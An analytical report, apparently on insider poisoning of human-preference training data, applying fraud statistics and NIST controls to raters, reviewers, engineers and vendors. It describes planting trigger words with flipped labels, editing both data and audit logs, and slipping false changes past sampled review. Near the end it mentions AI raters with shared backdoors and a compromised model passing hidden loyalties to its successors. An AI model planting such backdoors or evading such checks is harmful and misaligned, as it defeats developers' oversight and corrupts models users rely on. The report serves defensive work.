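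The damage also happens at a different time. ACFE's frauds had a median loss of $40,000 when caught within six months and $1,115,000 when they lasted more than five years, so catching a thief a few months sooner saves money. A poisoned comparison does no harm until the developer trains on it. Suppose rotation leads to a saboteur being caught in the eighth month instead of the twelfth, which is the difference ACFE found for fraud. If training begins in the third month, that is still too late to protect the model. The damage may not become visible until much later, when somebody uses the trigger.

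Poisoning is in one respect easier to undo than workplace fraud. In 56% of ACFE's cases, the organisation recovered none of its money. A developer that has recorded who rated what can delete a saboteur's comparisons and retrain from an earlier, clean version of the model. Retraining could be expensive and wouldn't fix copies that other people had already downloaded, but keeping the records would cost little by comparison.

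### Who would report a dishonest rater?

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE's data, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common means of detection. Employees supplied 55% of the tips and customers 21%. An office worker may see a colleague's forged invoice or overhear an odd phone call, but a rater working at home mostly sees the comparisons assigned to their own account.

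Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that access to information and the prospect of a financial reward both made people significantly more likely to report a fraud. Separation of duties gives raters more information by showing them prompts that other people wrote, but raters are likely to report a suspicious prompt only if the platform gives them a simple way to do so and pays them for the time. Members of the chat groups where people trade accounts know much more, but they may be breaking the rules themselves and would need some assurance that they wouldn't lose their work for reporting.

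Rewards for reporting fraud are harder to get right. In ACFE's survey, 14% of organisations offered them. Their median loss was only 7% lower than that of organisations without rewards, although they found frauds in 8 months instead of 12. If 2% of 1,000 raters each made one false accusation in the hope of a reward, the vendor could have 20 innocent suspects alongside the five real colluders in the earlier example. The vendor should therefore pay only when account records or a fresh set of ratings support the accusation.

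Contractors also need someone they can safely report to. Among ACFE's whistleblowers who went to a person instead of a formal reporting channel, 32% told their direct supervisor, the most common choice. A rater may not have a supervisor, or the supervisor may work for a vendor that would lose money if the developer rejected a batch. A reporting channel straight to the developer would avoid this conflict, and would be essential for complaints about the vendor's managers. In ACFE's survey, organisations with a hotline found frauds in 12 months, compared with 17 months for those without, though the earlier doubts about such comparisons apply here.

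ACFE also recommends fraud training, but its figures don't support its claim that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a useful tip. Of the employees who gave tips, 71% had received training, but 67% of all the organisations trained their employees, so most tips would have come from trained employees even if training made no difference. Adjusting for this reduces the ratio to about 1.2. General fraud training might help even less on a labelling platform, where raters would have to know that an odd word recurring in other people's prompts was worth reporting.

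## What security standards ask for, applied to a preference pipeline

Security standards specify who may do what on a computer system, so they are more useful to a developer dividing up its own pipeline than fraud records, which show how controls failed at other organisations. The standards are good evidence of what experienced practitioners demand, but much weaker evidence of what works, because their writers give a reason for each rule and rarely measure how much harm it prevents.

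### NIST's rules on duties, approvals and logs

US federal agencies choose their protections from NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). An August 2025 update did not change the controls described here.

AC-5, NIST's control on separation of duties, requires an organisation to document which duties need separating and set people's access permissions to match. NIST lets each organisation decide which duties to list, but one of its examples is especially important here: the people who administer access permissions should not also administer the audit functions. NIST also warns that conflicting duties can span several systems. For example, someone might have a reviewer's account on a vendor's labelling platform and editing rights in the developer's storage. The permissions on each system would look reasonable, and only a person who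 compared the two lists would notice the conflict.

Dual authorization, AC-3(2), requires two authorised people to approve certain commands before they run. The organisation decides which commands. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and considering the danger of delay where public safety depends on a fast response.

A related control requires two people to approve each system change, both with the skills to judge whether it is correct, so a manager who can't read the code can't be one of the approvers. NIST allows organisations to protect operational procedures the same way, so a developer could require two approvals for any edit to the manual that raters follow. This would have been a sensible precaution at Scale AI, where anyone with the link could edit some project documents.

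NIST is especially concerned about privileged staff who can alter the logs of their own actions. Its remedies include giving only a few people control of the logs, requiring two approvals for any deletion, and storing the logs on a separate machine or on media that nobody can overwrite.

### What newer AI security documents leave out

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft that adapts NIST's catalogue for companies that build the most advanced models. It aims to stop the most capable governments, whose operations are comparable to those of 1,000 experts with a budget of up to $1 billion. It requires developers to hold all external data in an isolated area until automated screening has cleared it, and people must review whatever the screening flags.

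A vendor's preference data would presumably count as external, but screening is poorly suited to it. An example with a flipped label contains an ordinary prompt, two ordinary answers and a choice, none of which looks malicious. Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They also require developers to record which version of the screening software examined which data, so that developers can repeat the check when the software improves.

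The draft applies dual authorization mainly to the trained model and the encryption keys that protect it. It doesn't discuss AC-5, but it covers only measures that take years to prepare, and developers are expected to adopt most existing high-security controls as well.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, focus more on training data. They name human feedback datasets as a target for insiders, and suspect that developers vet these datasets less carefully than text from the public internet, where everyone expects poisoning. They recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people for any change to a dataset, and a log of every filter and alteration.

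They also recommend that developers record where data came from, which means the address and date for web text and the model that produced any AI-generated text. They suggest no such record for human judgments. The obvious equivalent would show which accounts wrote the prompt, chose the answer and reviewed the choice, and when.

Neither document mentions raters. The closest is a footnote in which Banerjee and Aarne describe outsiders who coax a chatbot into bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up. Here too, one person writes the prompt and rates the answer, and no vendor has checked who that person is. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank what the field should work on. None of the ten priorities they considered most important concerns raters or feedback data.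 The experts may only have been thinking about hostile governments and stolen models, so the omission doesn't show that raters are safe.

Developers' public statements are vague. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections, but all full-time employees can read the full version, so the omissions don't hinder a dishonest employee. The roadmap also included a goal of systematically checking training data against Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave, but Anthropic retired that goal in October 2026. Blockchain News reports another goal of keeping comprehensive records of critical development work and using AI to search them for insider threats.

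Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, quote Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that stopping sophisticated insiders would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". They recommend that developers tell regulators, in confidence, how many employees and contractors have each level of access to internal models. The same figures for preference data would be informative, since they would show a regulator whether three people or three hundred can change a stored label.

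### Which jobs to keep apart

NIST leaves the list of duties in AC-5 blank, so a developer that followed the control would have to write its own. Besides the prompt writer, rater and reviewer, a preference pipeline needs someone to write gold questions, someone to assign tasks and someone to check workers' identities. A data engineer stores and filters the results, and a training approver decides when a dataset is ready to use. NIST's warning about logs adds a ninth job, the log keeper. Where software does one of these jobs, the person who controls the software holds the duty.

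| Jobs that one person should not combine | Fraud that the combination would allow | When to keep them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt writer and rater | Plant a secret word and mark the harmful answer as better | On each comparison |
| Rater and reviewer | Accept one's own false labels | On each comparison |
| Prompt writer and reviewer | Plant a secret word, then reject the honest labels so that only raters' mistakes survive | On each comparison |
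| Gold-question author and rater | Recognise the test items and lie only on the others | Throughout the project |
| Gold-question author and reviewer | Set wrong answers to some tests, then reject the work of honest raters who "fail" them | Throughout the project |
| Task assigner and prompt writer, rater or reviewer | Send planted prompts or chosen topics to oneself or a friend | Throughout the project |
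| Identity checker and prompt writer, rater or reviewer | Approve fake accounts for one's own use | Throughout the project |
| Identity checker and task assigner | Approve fake accounts, then give them every vote on a comparison | Throughout the project |
| Data engineer and training approver | Alter the dataset and approve it for use | For each version of the dataset |
| Data engineer and log keeper | Alter the dataset and the record of who produced it | Throughout the project |

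The third combination is easy to overlook because the prompt writer never chooses an answer. As with the two-rater agreement rule, the honest labels are removed and the mistakes stay, and the reviewer can give a plausible reason for each rejection.

Many other combinations of duties are fairly safe. For example, the same person can write gold questions and approve datasets for training, since neither job lets them insert a false label.

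### One engineer with access to both the data and the log

Suppose the vendor enforces every rule about raters, but one of the developer's engineers can edit both the stored comparisons and the log. The engineer puts a secret word and a false label in about 2,130 (5%) of the 42,530 comparisons in the worked example, then changes the log to match.

None of the controls on raters would stop this. The records would still show that different people wrote and rated each prompt, and the raters' gold-question scores would be unchanged. When writing and rating are separate jobs, about 224 raters would have to work together to control as many comparisons as the engineer can control alone. If someone finds the word later, the strange choices will be logged as the work of 1,000 innocent raters, about two each.

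Signed records would make the alteration detectable. A computer can reduce any record to a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters even one letter. Signing the fingerprint requires a secret key, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NIST recommends using such methods to tie information to the person who produced it, and keeping a chain of custody that records who handled it, when, and why.

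In a preference pipeline, the platform would sign the prompt together with the writer's account number. When the rater chose an answer, the platform would sign the prompt, both answers, the choice and the rater's account number. It would also sign the reviewer's verdict, and the vendor would sign the finished batch before sending it. If the engineer then changed 2,130 records, their signatures would no longer match, and a check before training would list exactly those records. Banerjee and Aarne note that a model is hard to check this way during training because its parameters keep changing. A finished batch of comparisons stays the same, so the developer can check it repeatedly.

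Engineers have good reasons to change data, such as removing duplicates or reversing labels that a filter has identified as mistakes. The developer can allow this by keeping the signed originals and storing each change as a separate entry, with the names of the engineer who proposed it and a second person who approved it. Software would then build the training dataset from the originals and the approved changes.

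If edits to fewer than 100 records needed no approval, the engineer could alter all 2,130 in 22 batches. The limit should apply to each engineer's total, or the developer should require approval for every edit. The system could also prohibit changes to the wording of a prompt or answer and let engineers delete the whole record instead. The engineer could then no longer plant a secret word, even if the approver were careless.

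Reading a sample of the changes is a weak check. Suppose a filter reverses 4,253 labels, a tenth of the dataset, and the engineer has hidden 213 false reversals among them. An approver who reads 50 of the reversals will see two or three of the false ones on average. But people disagreed with 8% of the reversals made by even a good filter in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The approver would therefore expect to disagree with about four of the 50 if the engineer were honest and about six if the engineer were dishonest, a difference that could easily be chance.

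It would be better for the approver to read the filter's code, run it on the signed originals and compare the results with the engineer's. This would expose any reversal the engineer had added by hand. To get past this check, the engineer would have to hide the attack in the code or in the scoring model that the filter uses. The attack would be harder to find in the scoring model, because nobody can tell what a model was trained to do by reading its parameters.

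Several other frauds would remain possible:

- A rater who lies still produces a valid signature. The signature shows which account made the choice, and a rented account can sign just as well as an honest one.
- Staff who control the platform's signing keys can create false records with valid signatures. Sending each record to the developer as soon as the rater clicks would at least prevent them from rewriting old ones.
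- An engineer could leave the approved dataset alone and alter the copy on a training machine, unless that machine checks the signatures itself.
- The engineer and the approver could collude, so the lessons of the bribery experiments about fixed partners and private talks apply to them too.
- Senior managers could order staff to skip the checks. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need.

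### Cost, delay and shortages of people

Developers have understandable reasons for not already working this way. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their recommendations would slow people down enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

Splitting prompt writing from rating is cheaper than paying for second opinions, because each comparison still needs only one judgment. However, the rater has to read a prompt that somebody else wrote. If this takes an extra minute per comparison at $20 an hour (both illustrative figures), 42,530 comparisons would cost about $14,000 more.

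The possible loss of quality is a more serious concern. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet knows what they wanted and can tell which answer solved the problem, but a separate rater may not. The prompt writer could leave the rater a note explaining what they wanted. A saboteur could use such notes to mislead raters, but a reviewer could read them.

Conversations with several turns are also awkward because the prompt writer needs an answer before typing the next message. A developer can let the writer pick the answer that continues the conversation and have someone else provide the training label later. With weekly batches like those Meta used for Llama 2, the second person would have several days to do it.

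Two-person approval could cause trouble in an emergency, for example if private medical records turned up in a batch an hour before training. A developer could let any one engineer remove data from a training run but require two people to add or change it. Removing data can also bias a model, so someone else should review each removal afterwards. NIST allows emergency overrides of access controls as long as the system records them.

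Specialists are harder to replace. If a developer can find only one doctor able to judge medical answers in Swahili, nobody can properly review that doctor's work. The developer could instead train the reward model with and without the doctor's comparisons and look for differences on prompts unrelated to medicine. This would limit one specialist's influence on the model outside their field, but it wouldn't reveal bad medical judgments. Nobody seems to have tried it as a defence against poisoning.

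A small team can cover all nine jobs with five people and still follow the rules in the table. Three people can write, rate and review one another's comparisons. A fourth can assign tasks, write gold questions and do the data engineering. A fifth can check identities, keep the log and approve datasets, but must be able to understand the fourth's code.

But random assignment is almost useless in a team this small. If two of the three people who write and rate are colluding, each prompt one of them writes has a 50% chance of going to the other, compared with 0.4% for the five colluders in a workforce of 1,000. An outside audit would probably help such a team more than stricter internal rules. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that dividing technical work too finely gives more power to the few people who still understand the whole system.

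### Vendors whose staff the developer cannot see

A developer that buys its data may not know who holds which job. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that contracts pass security requirements down to subcontractors and that developers use several suppliers where possible. A contract makes it easier to punish a vendor after a fraud, but it doesn't show the developer whether two accounts belong to one person. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on how data suppliers could prove their data are sound.

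In the meantime, the developer can take over some of the vendor's jobs by writing the gold questions and assigning the tasks itself, sending prompts written by one vendor's workers to another vendor's raters. Even a manager who controlled one vendor's entire workforce could not then send a planted prompt to a friendly rater. The manager could still flip labels on the other vendor's prompts, so the developer would also need to limit how much of each topic any one vendor rates.

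This fails if the same people work for both vendors, which is likely when both recruit online. An independent identity checker could give each worker a code that stays the same across vendors, so the developer would see that one person had two accounts without learning the person's name. The developer would still not detect a manager paying a team of real people to follow instructions.

### AI raters and reviewers built on one model

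Using AI models to rate and review seems to remove many of these difficulties. They are cheap and fast, and nobody can bribe them. If the developer has saved the exact model, its instructions and its random settings, an auditor can also rerun the same judgments to see whether anyone has altered the stored choices, a check that is impossible with people.

A developer that uses one model as both rater and reviewer has separated the roles in name only. Under NIST's rules for filters that screen data between systems, two filters are independent only if they use different underlying code, so that one flaw can't defeat both. Thiergart and colleagues similarly require two encryption devices from different suppliers on each connection between sites. Two copies of one model with different instructions would not meet this standard, because any hidden backdoor would be in both.

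If a model misses 10% of false labels, adding a second reviewer with independent errors would reduce that to 1%, but adding a second copy of the same model would leave it close to 10%. Models from different companies are better, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that they still share many mistakes. Banerjee and Aarne also describe an experiment in which an AI judge was told exactly how an attack worked and still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

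A developer should be especially careful about using a model to rate data for its own successor. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which one model picked up another's traits from data that seemed unrelated to those traits, but only when both came from the same base model. They warn that a compromised model could pass hidden loyalties to later models through the data it generates. It isn't clear whether a model's choices between two answers could carry such traits as effectively as the text it generates.

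AI raters also concentrate power in the people who manage them. An engineer who can edit the AI rater's instructions controls every label. If that engineer also writes the reviewer's instructions, one person controls both rating and review, whichever models the developer uses. Different people should control the two sets of instructions, and a second person should approve every change.

A third person can test the reviewer by planting comparisons with known false labels, a method that Banerjee and Aarne recommend for data filters. A reviewer that misses a tenth of such labels would catch all 30 in a planted set only about 4% of the time, so a perfect score would be reassuring about that kind of error. It would be little evidence of how well the reviewer catches attacks that the tester hadn't thought of. The developer has to remove the planted comparisons before training.
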